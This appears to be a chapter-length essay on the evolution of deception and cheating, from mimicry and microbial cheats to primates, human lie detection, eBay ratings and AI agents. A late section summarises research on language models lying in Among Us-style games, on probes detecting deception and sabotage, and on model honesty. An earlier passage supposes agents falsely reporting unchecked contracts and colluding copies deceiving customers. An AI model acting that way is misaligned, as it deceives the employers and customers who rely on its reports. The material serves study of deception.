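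If mimicry is frequency-dependent, a mimic should do best when it is rare. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports this pattern in a harmless sea snake near New Caledonia that can be black, banded or in between. Over 18 years of surveys, each color gained more new snakes in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common. Shine and colleagues attribute this to mimicry, but predators that learn to look for the most common color could produce a similar pattern. According to *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes*, such doubts are hard to settle because biologists rarely have the ideal evidence, which would show how much an animal's chance of survival depends on its resemblance to the dangerous species.

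Drongos deceive many other species, but they are also targets of deception. The African cuckoo lays its eggs in their nests and leaves them to raise the chick. On average, its eggs are almost indistinguishable from drongo eggs, but drongo eggs vary greatly between females, so a cuckoo's egg often doesn't match the others in the nest. *When perfection isn't enough* estimates that drongos reject 93.7 percent of cuckoo eggs. Adult African cuckoos also look like hawks, a resemblance that deters the hosts of some other cuckoo species. In *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, researchers placed models of both birds at drongo nests, and the drongos attacked the cuckoo as readily as the hawk.

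## Experimental populations: how cheats and cooperators coexist

Microbiologists can mix strains in any proportion and follow them for 50 generations in a week. Field biologists can count false signals, but they can rarely change how common deceivers are and watch what happens. Most of the microbial experiments study cheats, individuals that benefit from cooperation while contributing less than their share. These cheats needn't send false signals, because they can leave the work to others, but the experiments can still show whether exploiters take over, die out or settle at a steady share of the population.

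### The stable mixture

Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and earn these payoffs, measured in offspring:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 3 | 1 |
| Cheat earns | 5 | 0 |

A cheat does better than a cooperator if its partner cooperates, but worse if its partner cheats, because then neither does the work. If 90 percent of the population cooperates, cheats score 4.5 on average and cooperators score 2.8, so cheats spread. If 10 percent cooperates, cheats score 0.5 and cooperators 1.2, so cooperators spread.

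When a share *x* cooperates, a cooperator earns 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*, and a cheat earns 5*x*. These are equal when *x* is one third. More generally, the stable share of cooperators is

*s*/(*s* + *t*)

Here *s* is how much more a cooperator earns than a cheat when the partner cheats (1 in the table), and *t* is how much more a cheat earns when the partner cooperates (2 in the table). Doubling *s* would raise the cooperators' share to one half. If *s* were negative, as in a prisoner's dilemma, cheats would always do better and take over.

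A stable mixture isn't necessarily good for the population. In this example everyone earns about 1.67, when they could all earn 3 by cooperating.

### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast has payoffs of roughly this kind. To live on sucrose, a yeast cell makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The splitting happens outside the cell membrane, so about 99 percent of the glucose and fructose drifts away to other cells. Cells without the invertase gene spend no resources making the enzyme and live on the sugar that drifts past.

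In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew the two kinds together in well-mixed cultures, where cheats had full access to the shared sugar, and both kinds persisted. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* explains that when producers are rare there is little shared sugar, and the 1 percent they keep lets them outgrow the cheats. This private benefit makes *s* positive. When Gore and his colleagues made cooperation a greater burden, the cooperators' share fell. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperation spread in yeast that kept more of the sugar.

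In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (2010), MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues found that yeast populations containing both cheats and cooperators could grow more than populations of cooperators alone, partly because yeast use sugar less efficiently when it is plentiful.

### How cheats make a population fragile

Cheats may do no visible damage until conditions get worse. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) grew yeast on sucrose and each day moved one part in 667 of the culture to fresh medium. Mixed populations settled at 8.6 percent cooperators, yet were only about 3 percent smaller than populations of cooperators alone.

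The researchers then put six pure and six mixed populations through a single 32,000-fold dilution. All the pure populations recovered, and all the mixed ones died out. Yeast grow quickly on sucrose only if enough cooperators are nearby to supply glucose. Based on the reported densities, the dilution left about 370 cooperators in each pure culture and about 30 in each mixed one. Cooperators can increase their share of a collapsing population, because they keep a little of the sugar they produce and so have an advantage over the cheats, but the population still dies out.

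The speed of environmental change also affected survival. When Sanchez and Gore suddenly raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed populations survived, but all six survived when they made the same change in two steps ten days apart. The pure populations survived both treatments.

Cheats do more visible damage in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, thousands of its cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies. More than 90 percent of them may die, while a minority turn into tough spores that can survive until conditions improve. In 2000 Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski tested mutants that couldn't form fruiting bodies properly. Some came from lines that had spent 1,000 generations in conditions where social behavior had no benefit. When mixed with normal cells, several mutants cheated by producing more than their share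 of the spores.

That advantage can be large. In an experiment in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, cheats were 1 percent of the starting cells and produced about 25 percent of the spores, so each cheat left about 33 times as many spores as each cooperator. But Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) found in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* that a cheat of this kind needs enough normal cells around it, because it relies on a signal they make.

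The project page *MyxoEE-2* describes an experiment in which Francesca Fiegna and Velicer followed three cheats over a longer period. Each cheat started as 1 percent of a mixture with the same cooperator and went through five cycles of growth and starvation. In some populations, cheats and cooperators coexisted for long periods. In others, the cheats became so common that few cells could make spores, and the population crashed. Some crashes wiped out only the cheats, while others wiped out the whole population.

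After one crash, a single mutation turned a surviving cheat into a new cooperator, which Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues described in 2006 and named Phoenix. According to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, Phoenix produced more surviving cells than either of the original strains and displaced them both, and its cheating parent couldn't exploit it. Phoenix evolved by luck, since most of the mixed populations died out. But *Cheater-resistance is not futile* (2009) found that the presence of a cheat among randomly mutated social amoebae can also favor resistant strains, which do not necessarily exploit others.

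### Who competes with whom

In a well-mixed flask, cheats and cooperators share the same food. But if the population is divided into groups, cooperators can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. Suppose two tubes start with 100 cells each, with 90 cooperators in the first and 10 in the second. The first tube grows to 1,000 cells and the second to only 200. The cooperators' share falls from 90 to 88 percent in the first tube and from 10 to 8 percent in the second, but their share of all the cells rises from 50 to about 75 percent because the first tube grew much more.

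This works only if the more productive tube contributes more cells to the next generation. If a researcher takes the same number of cells from each tube, cooperators start the next round as 48 percent of the population, and cheats are winning.

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect the lungs. When iron is scarce, its cells release pyoverdin, a molecule that captures iron, which neighboring cells can also use. Cooperators' colonies are green because of the pyoverdin, while cheats that produce none form white colonies, so the researchers could count both.

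Each population occupied 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats. In half the populations, a single clone founded each tube, so cells shared iron only with close relatives; in the other half, two clones did. After a day's growth, the researchers either pooled all the tubes and picked colonies at random to start the next round, or took equal numbers of colonies from every tube. They ran each of the four combinations four times, for about 42 generations.

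Cooperators did better in tubes founded by one clone and when the researchers pooled the tubes. Their share rose significantly only when both conditions held. It fell in two of the other combinations and did not change significantly in the third. Having relatives as neighbors helped cooperators less when every tube contributed equally, because they then competed mainly with those relatives.

The biologist William Hamilton gave the standard rule for cooperation among relatives. As Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, explain, selection favors costly help when

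*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their genetic relatedness. If help costs 1 and provides 3, it spreads when *r* is above one third. The condition for helping strangers with good reputations has the same form, with the chance of knowing a stranger's record in place of *r*. Hamilton's rule in this form assumes that relatives don't compete with each other for the same places. If all competition is among neighbors, relatedness can't favor costly help at all.

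Cells in the wild often live among close relatives. Jahan and colleagues report relatedness of 0.86 to 0.97 within wild fruiting bodies of *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a social amoeba in which about a fifth of the cells die to build a stalk that holds up the spores. At a relatedness of 0.9, that sacrifice can spread if the benefit to the other cells is only about 1.1 times the loss to the cells that die. Distance alone may be enough to keep relatives together, since patches of related amoebae form in the laboratory if their founders are a couple of millimeters apart. Cheats that do well in a flask may therefore have few unrelated cells to exploit in soil.

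Population structure protects some kinds of cooperation more than others. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reduced populations of *Myxococcus* to a small number of cells, which tends to make the survivors' descendants closely related. This favored two cooperative traits, growth and the formation of fruiting bodies, but not two others, predation and the revival of spores.

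Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. They found that a population collapse caused by cheats can help cooperation recover if the population is spatially divided. When few cells remain, some groups may by chance contain only cooperators, and those groups can grow back.

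Cooperators can also limit who benefits from their work. In *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) found that many natural communities of *Pseudomonas* in soil and ponds include strains that make little or no pyoverdin. These strains have receptors for several kinds of pyoverdin made by others. But producers make different kinds, and a cheat without the matching receptor can't use the iron that pyoverdin collects.

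### Males that sneak

Some animals have two kinds of male, one of which exploits the other's work. The biologist Mart Gross studied the best-known case, the bluegill sunfish of North American lakes. Some males grow large, build nests and guard the eggs. Others, called sneakers, mature years earlier at a much smaller size. They dart into a guarded nest while a female is laying and release their own sperm, and the nest's owner then cares for the sneakers' young along with his own. Gross argued that frequency dependence can keep both kinds in the population, because sneakers do worse as they become more common and compete with one another for a limited number of nests.

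Suppose sneakers together always father 20 percent of the young. If they are 20 percent of males, the average sneaker has as many young as the average nest-holder. If they are only 10 percent, he has more than twice as many, and if they are 40 percent, he has fewer than half as many. A 20 percent share is realistic for fish. *Body Size Correlates with Fertilization Success but not Gonad Size* found that sneakers fathered about 24 percent of the young in grass gobies, and cites figures usually below 20 percent for other fish whose males guard nests. A proper comparison must also count males that die before breeding, because nest-holders take longer to mature.

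But coexistence doesn't prove that the two kinds do equally well. *Multiple mating and a low incidence of cuckoldry for nest-holding males* notes that a male's condition or surroundings may determine which tactic he uses. A small male who can't defend a nest may leave more young by sneaking than by trying to hold one, even if he leaves fewer than a large male. Sneaking would then persist because some males are always small.

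Sneaking isn't always deception either. A male who hides behind a plant and rushes in sends no signal. But older bluegill sneakers can deceive nest-holders into letting them in by looking and behaving like females. This fails if nest-holders learn to tell the difference.

### Cleaner fish with an audience

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. But they prefer to eat the clients' mucus, which counts as cheating. Clients jolt when bitten, so researchers can count the bites.

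A client bitten by a cleaner usually swims away if it can visit other cleaners. This is partner choice, and the cleaner loses a client. If the client has access to only one cleaner, it usually punishes the cleaner by chasing it. Either response can affect a cleaner's future meals, because clients come back often. *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* reports that one species of rabbitfish visits cleaners 144 times a day on average.

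Cleaners also punish one another. When a male and a female clean a client together, each has an incentive to bite first, because the biter gets the mucus and both lose the client. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that pairs still usually give better service than a female cleaning alone, mainly because females cheat less when they work with a male. The larger male may chase a female that bites, which protects the client as well as his own meal.

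Clients can also learn by watching. In 2006 Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behavior they couldn't judge. They also tested whether cleaners could learn to behave better when their behavior affected their access to other clients, using plastic plates as clients, fish flakes as parasites and prawn as mucus. *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species* describes a later version of the test, in which a cleaner can eat from two plates, each with two pieces of flake and two of prawn. If it eats any prawn, the researchers take both plates away, so to get the most food it must eat all the flakes before touching the prawn it prefers.

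In 2011 Ana Pinto and colleagues found the same restraint with live clients. Cleaners bit a client less when other clients were nearby. This is one of the clearest animal examples of reputation encouraging cooperation. The fish don't need to share information about cleaners, because a bystander can see what happens and choose accordingly.

Some cleaner wrasse use good service to one client to deceive bystanders. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, describe cleaners that stroke small resident clients with their fins, which attracts larger bystanders, and then bite the bystanders when they come close. This deception can work only while most cleaners that treat clients well in public also treat the next client well.

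### Whether supposed cheats really gain

Ghoul, Griffin and West argued in 2014 that biologists should define a cheat by its effect on fitness. The cheat must benefit from another individual's cooperation, and the cooperator must lose as a result. On this definition, an individual that contributes less isn't necessarily a cheat, because it may not be better off. For example, a yeast strain that makes no invertase because its natural habitat contains no sucrose isn't a cheat, even if it can live off its neighbors in a laboratory.

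Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, says that about a tenth of yeast strains don't secrete invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains from natural habitats and found that every one produced it. Three other strains, from sugary nectar, had extra copies of the gene and produced more. Bozdag and Greig suggest that differences in local sucrose supplies might explain the variation better than cheating does. So although the yeast experiments are good evidence of what cheats can do, they give little reason to think that yeast in nature face them often.

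Biologists have a similar dispute about mutualism, cooperation between species. Emily Jones and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a cheat must have above-average fitness and leave its partner with below-average fitness. They reviewed several well-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners, but very little evidence that any met this definition. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* applies the definition to simulated plants and fungi that trade resources. In many cases, neither side could change its terms to benefit itself and harm its partner, so cheating was impossible. Models that assume every contribution lowers the giver's fitness rule out this result, but a plant with more sugar than it can use may lose nothing by giving some away.

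This may help explain a pattern described in *The Hole Truth*, a paper on bumblebees that rob flowers. Partners who give nothing in return are widespread in natural mutualisms, but there are few convincing examples of effective sanctions. If many of these partners gain little from cheating, cooperation can survive without much punishment.

Definitions based on fitness are also difficult to apply, because the result depends on when a researcher measures. At the stable mixture in the payoff table, cheats get the same payoff as cooperators, so their fitness is average and they would not meet Jones and colleagues' standard, although they would have met it while they were rare and spreading. The *Myxococcus* mutants that made up 1 percent of the cells but produced a quarter of the spores clearly gained, and the cleaner that bites a bystander gets a meal it prefers. It is less clear that a small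 sneaker male does better than his rivals.

### What applies to other agents

Private benefit works the same way for people and AI agents as for yeast. Suppose several companies' agents share a database of verified facts. An agent that copies from it without checking saves effort, and if all agents do this, errors accumulate and nobody benefits. But if an agent can use each fact it verifies for a day before sharing it, checking remains worthwhile even when most others don't check.

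The *Pseudomonas* experiment is relevant to anyone who selects agents that work in teams. If a developer keeps the highest scorer from every team, an agent can succeed by taking credit for its teammates' work, much as a cheat can when every tube contributes equally. Helpful agents have a better chance if the developer instead keeps the teams with the best joint results, but choosing between teams accomplishes little if they are all equally cooperative.

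Hamilton's rule is harder to apply to AI agents. Copies of one AI model resemble genetically identical organisms, and if a developer keeps or discards them together, a version whose copies exploit one another does badly. But this selection doesn't favor honesty toward customers, who aren't copies, and closely related agents might cooperate to deceive those customers. Microbial experiments also leave out much of what protects customers in a market, such as reviews.

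Free-riders and liars differ most in how they fail when they become common. Yeast cheats run short of sugar because too few cells are making it. Liars run out of believers only if receivers notice the lies, so deception may remain advantageous at much higher frequencies than simple free-riding. Some cheats combine the two strategies. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which selection can favor individuals that manipulate others' behavior as well as adjusting their own.

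AI agents that withhold work will often have to lie about it. A bacterium that makes no pyoverdin doesn't have to report what it did, but an agent hired to check a contract has to report what it found. If it skips the check and reports no problems, it has deceived its employer, who can discover the lie by checking a few clauses.

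## Comparative studies and detection tests: whether deceivers or detectors gain

An employer who can check a few clauses of a contract doesn't need to be good at spotting liars. When checking is difficult, the outcome depends more on whether the liar or the listener is cleverer. If greater intelligence helps liars more than listeners, deception should become more common as agents become more capable. Biologists have argued about a version of this idea for decades, drawing on evidence from monkeys and apes.

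### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. Unlike the trees a monkey feeds in, its companions might learn to outwit it. When some monkeys become more cunning, the rest face a harder problem, and selection favors more cunning in them too. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. On this view, primate brains grew because animals that could outmaneuver their companions left more offspring. Outmaneuvering includes deceit, but also forming alliances and remembering who helped whom.

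Byrne and Whiten collected field researchers' reports of tactical deception, in which an animal uses an ordinary act where a companion will probably misread it, and benefits from the mistake. Binning and colleagues retell a classic case in which a young baboon that nobody had attacked gave distress calls near an adult with food. Its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster ate the food. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* analyzed the collected reports, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group, and found unusually high levels of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees, but no reports for lemurs and their close relatives.

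Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared these reports with brain measurements. Zimmer (2004), in *Machiavellian Monkeys*, reports that the comparison covered 18 species from all the major branches of primates. People have watched chimpanzees far more than most other primates, so Byrne and Corp controlled for how much each species had been studied. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of learning and planning, still deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

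In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne explained that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including their kinship and past fights and friendships. But an animal needs the same knowledge to see through a deceiver. The reports record tricks that scientists noticed, not how often the intended victims saw through them, so they can't show which side gained more from a larger neocortex.

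The reports also depend on observers' judgment. Correcting for effort doesn't help if observers expect chimpanzees to be clever and so interpret ambiguous acts as deceit. In *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, Sándor, Könnyű and Miklósi (2021) asked experts and lay people to assess a video of a puffin apparently using a tool. They concluded that uncertainty among experts makes research based on anecdotes vulnerable. Byrne and Corp's result is therefore moderate evidence that cleverer primates deceive more. It isn't a rule for animals in general, since drongos deceive in elaborate ways with very small brains.

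### Cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, proposed that deception depends less on brains than on how much animals cooperate. Their model has three kinds of individual. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Open cheats never help. Deceivers never help either, but pay a cost *d* to hide it. Help costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient. Cooperators mistakenly help open cheats a share *s* of the time, and fail to recognize a deceiver with probability *q*. A rare deceiver does better than the cooperators around it when

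*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

Suppose giving help lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the recipient's by 1.5, cooperators help cheats they recognize 20 percent of the time, and hiding lowers a cheat's payoff by 0.1. Cooperators interacting with each other gain 1 per round. A deceiver gains more than that only if it fools cooperators more than two-thirds of the time.

If deceivers always succeed that often, they take over. Once nobody is left to fool, open cheats replace them because they save the cost of hiding, and cooperation ends. Deceivers last only if cooperators get better at spotting them as deception becomes more common. McNally and Jackson modeled this by making *q* equal to the share of the population that doesn't deceive. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, and everyone earns 0.35 per round instead of 1. If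 hiding costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, cooperators make up about 68 percent.

McNally and Jackson then tested whether more cooperative primates deceive more. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3, with a point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. They updated Byrne and Whiten's catalogue of reported deception and controlled for research effort using the number of papers published on each species between 1982 and 2012. Species with higher scores had significantly more reports of deception, both in the wild and with captive animals included. Neocortex size had no significant effect once they took cooperation into account. However, 24 species are too few to separate such closely related influences reliably, so neocortex size may still have an effect.

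McNally and Jackson warn that nearly all the reports are anecdotes, and they describe their comparison as initial support, not an authoritative test. If they are right, trust creates the opportunity to deceive, so trust and deception can increase together, but deceivers can't last without cooperators. Optimists and pessimists about competition would then each be partly correct.

### Diet or companions

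The claim that social life drove the growth of primate brains has met a more direct challenge. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recounts noticing as a doctoral student that two earlier studies contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and females mate with one another. Each was presented as support for the social hypothesis.

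In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 species, over three times as many as previous studies, according to *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017). After controlling for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system didn't predict brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit also supplies more energy for a large brain.

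This result depends on the choice of data. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that the link with fruit lost statistical significance when they updated the diet data, and that group size became significant when they used different brain measurements. They also tested every combination of six possible explanations on 40 species. The number of females in a group predicted neocortex size in all 32 models that included it, but predicted whole-brain size in only four. Fruit predicted whole-brain size in 26 of 32 models and neocortex size in none. Body size explains over 90 percent of the differences in brain size among primates, which leaves little for any rival theory to explain.

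Other analyses have found evidence for both causes. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, allowed for the time brains take to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 species, brains became relatively larger after shifts to more complex social systems and relatively smaller after shifts to eating leaves. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that distance traveled each day and population density both helped explain brain size in 16 species.

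Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), object to treating diet and social life as rival explanations for brain size. A species might need a larger brain to live in large groups, but be able to grow one only if it eats well enough to fuel it. Diet would then predict brain size without being the reason for it. Consistent with this, Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports that across 31 pairs of related species, brain growth went with larger groups, which protect primates from predators, and was substantial only in species that ate more fruit.

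None of these results shows whether deceivers or detectors gain. If the need to find fruit drove brain growth, clever deception could be a by-product. Even if social life drove it, the advantage may have come from keeping track of cheats rather than from cheating.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists can measure detection directly by showing people a mixture of true and false statements. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of such experiments, which included 24,483 judges. Without special training or equipment, the judges classified 54 percent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognized 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the true statements.

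The communication researcher Timothy Levine attributes the difference to a presumption of truth. People believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually serves them well because most statements are true. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that he published with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster in 2010, 60 percent reported telling no lies in the previous day, and about 5 percent told almost half of all the lies. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* similarly describes the presumption as making communication possible but leaving people open to occasional deception.

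Bond and DePaulo's figures show why believing people is sensible. If one statement in ten were a lie, someone who judged as their participants did would be right about 60 percent of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. Only about 12 percent of the first person's accusations would be correct, compared with 10 percent for accusations made at random.

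Detection this weak favors deceivers when customers judge strangers by what they say and how they say it. Customers who chose agents on this basis would hire 61 percent of honest agents and 53 percent of liars, so lying would be more profitable whenever it raised the profit on a job by more than about 15 percent.

But people outside the laboratory have other ways to detect lies. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie in the past. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. Similarly, a shop assistant who can't tell a thief from a nervous customer can still discover a theft by counting the stock. The 54 percent figure measures how well people detect lies by reading a speaker, so it greatly underestimates how well a buyer who can check the goods will do.

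### Lies that the liar believes

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to better deceive others. McNally and Jackson summarize the reasoning: deliberate lying takes mental effort, which can produce signs such as nervousness. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids that effort, and others who discover the truth may forgive the falsehood as a mistake.

One objection is that liars hardly need the help of self-deception, since listeners detect lies little better than chance. William von Hippel and Trivers answered in 2011 that laboratory experiments understate how well people detect lies, because the liars are strangers telling unimportant lies and the judges usually can't question them. Critics also point out that false beliefs are dangerous to the person who holds them. A man who overrates his strength may win some arguments but also start fights he will lose.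 The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that self-deception could be a by-product of the way the mind works, with no advantage of its own.

In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of the idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others better. Participants took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Those participants became more confident about their results, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. This is good evidence that people adjust their beliefs when persuasion pays, though it can't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose.

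Self-deception helps deceivers against anyone who looks for signs of lying, but not against someone who compares the claim with the facts, as an examiner could by looking up the participants' scores. The same is true of the AI system in Hendrycks's argument, which sincerely overrates its own plans.

### Language models as liars and detectives

AI researchers often test both deception and detection with hidden-role games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of these games, Among Us. Most players are Crewmates, who have to finish a set of tasks, and a few are Impostors, who secretly eliminate Crewmates. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject, so an Impostor has to deceive the others to survive.

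In 2023 Aidan O'Gara used a similar game, Hoodwinked, to compare three generations of OpenAI's models. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. *Lies We Can See* (2026) notes that the stronger models gained mainly by being more persuasive in discussion, not by acting differently.

Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play Among Us in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful behavior, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Progress therefore seemed to help Impostors more than Crewmates within the game.

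The researchers had much better results with probes, simple external classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on examples of a model pretending to be dishonest, then tested them on statements from the game. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, the probes rated the deceptive one as more suspicious over 95 percent of the time. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can also detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words.

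*Telling FIBS* also shows how strongly a model's role affects its honesty. Seven models played both sides, and an AI judge that knew the facts checked their public statements. The models lied readily as Impostors but very rarely as Crewmates, so skill at lying didn't make them lie when their side had nothing to gain from it. To collect 1,616 examples of Crewmates lying, the researchers had to instruct them to do it. Without those examples, a probe could have scored well by recognizing Impostors instead of lies.

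Equivocation may be a bigger problem than outright lying, however. According to *Lies We Can See*, Milkowski and Weninger found in 2026 that models playing Among Us deceived mostly by equivocating. The Among Us data in *Telling FIBS* exclude statements that mislead without asserting anything false, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence of how well it would detect equivocation.

### Reasoning and honesty

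These games require some players to deceive, but *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) let models choose whether to be honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers measured which option each model favored when it had to answer immediately and after it reasoned for up to 64 sentences.

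The models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered at once, though less often when they stood to lose more by being honest. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. This held for several families of small and medium-sized open models. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model from Google, also became more honest when it reasoned, but extra reasoning made almost no further difference. People seem to show the opposite pattern, as Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made them more honest.

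The arguments in the written reasoning don't fully explain the change, since many of the texts listed points on both sides and left the outcome open. Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable. When they reworded a dilemma, asked it again or added random noise to a model's internal activity, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Reasoning may have a similar effect, by giving a model more chances to switch from a deceptive answer to an honest one.

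*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reasoned at greater length when researchers told them to answer untruthfully, perhaps because they had to depart from their training to be honest. Some checked that their answer was false before giving it. The extra text makes lying slightly more expensive, but a few cents of computing won't deter an agent that stands to gain much more.

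These results count against the idea that more reasoning automatically produces more deception. They are weaker evidence about competing agents, because the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment gave advice and had nothing to gain, and their honesty may reflect what developers had selected for. Yuan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which deception increased with model size and with the amount of reasoning. The competing agents in *Evolving Deception* gradually became more deceptive.

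The experiment also tested detection. Gemini 3 Flash read another model's reasoning, cut off before the decision, and predicted what the model would recommend. It was right about 97 percent of the time when the recommendation turned out to be honest and 53 percent when it was deceptive. These predictions are still useful because they missed nearly half of the deceptive cases but wrongly flagged only 3 percent of the honest ones, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53 percent figure as no better than chance. Bond and DePaulo's judges missed a similar share of lies and disbelieved 39 percent of true statements, though their task was different.

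### Whether smarter means more deceptive

More capable agents are better at lying, but also at detecting lies by reading records, comparing accounts and testing claims. The payoff condition for reputation shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose a supplier gives next year's earnings a weight of 0.9 relative to this year's, can add 30 percent to its profit by overcharging, and has customers who discover one false invoice in fifty. Honesty is then more profitable only if overcharging adds less than 18 percent, so the supplier overcharges. A more capable supplier might find ways to add 90 percent. But if its customers' software checks every invoice against the delivery records and catches one false invoice in five, the limit rises to 180 percent and honesty is more profitable.

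In the trust game with paid inspections, software that cut the cost of a check by 90% would also cut the share of cheats by 90%.

This depends on both sides having access to similar ability. A company with the latest model may easily deceive a customer who has an old one or none. Even better software can't check a claim that leaves no evidence, such as a seller's statement about the lowest price it would accept. Such bluffs will probably become more profitable as agents become more persuasive.

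Probes could help where records don't, but most of their flags can be wrong when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest statements. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, only about one flag in six is correct. A developer can treat a flag as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a lie. Most customers couldn't use a probe because they lack access to the model's weights, so they would have to rely on an auditor or on the agent's past conduct.

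## Market records and field experiments: what a good name is worth

Since the 1990s, online marketplaces have published records that let customers judge sellers by their past conduct. Most of the evidence comes from eBay, an auction site where buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. eBay displayed each seller's net score, the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Buyers usually paid before receiving the goods, so a dishonest seller could send something worse than promised, or nothing.

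### One dealer under eight names

Highly rated sellers may earn more because of their ratings, or because they also take better photographs and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated the effect of ratings from these other advantages. One of the researchers, John Swanson, dealt in vintage postcards and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no record. He gave all the buyers the same service.

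Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more when Swanson used his usual name. He also sold 63 percent of the lots he listed under that name, compared with 56 percent under the new ones. The estimate of the premium is imprecise, and the results are compatible with anything from a 1 percent discount to a premium of about 18 percent. Some of the difference may also have come from old customers who trusted him from experience, whatever his public score. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on lots under his usual name and 11 percent under the new names, counting each person once per lot.

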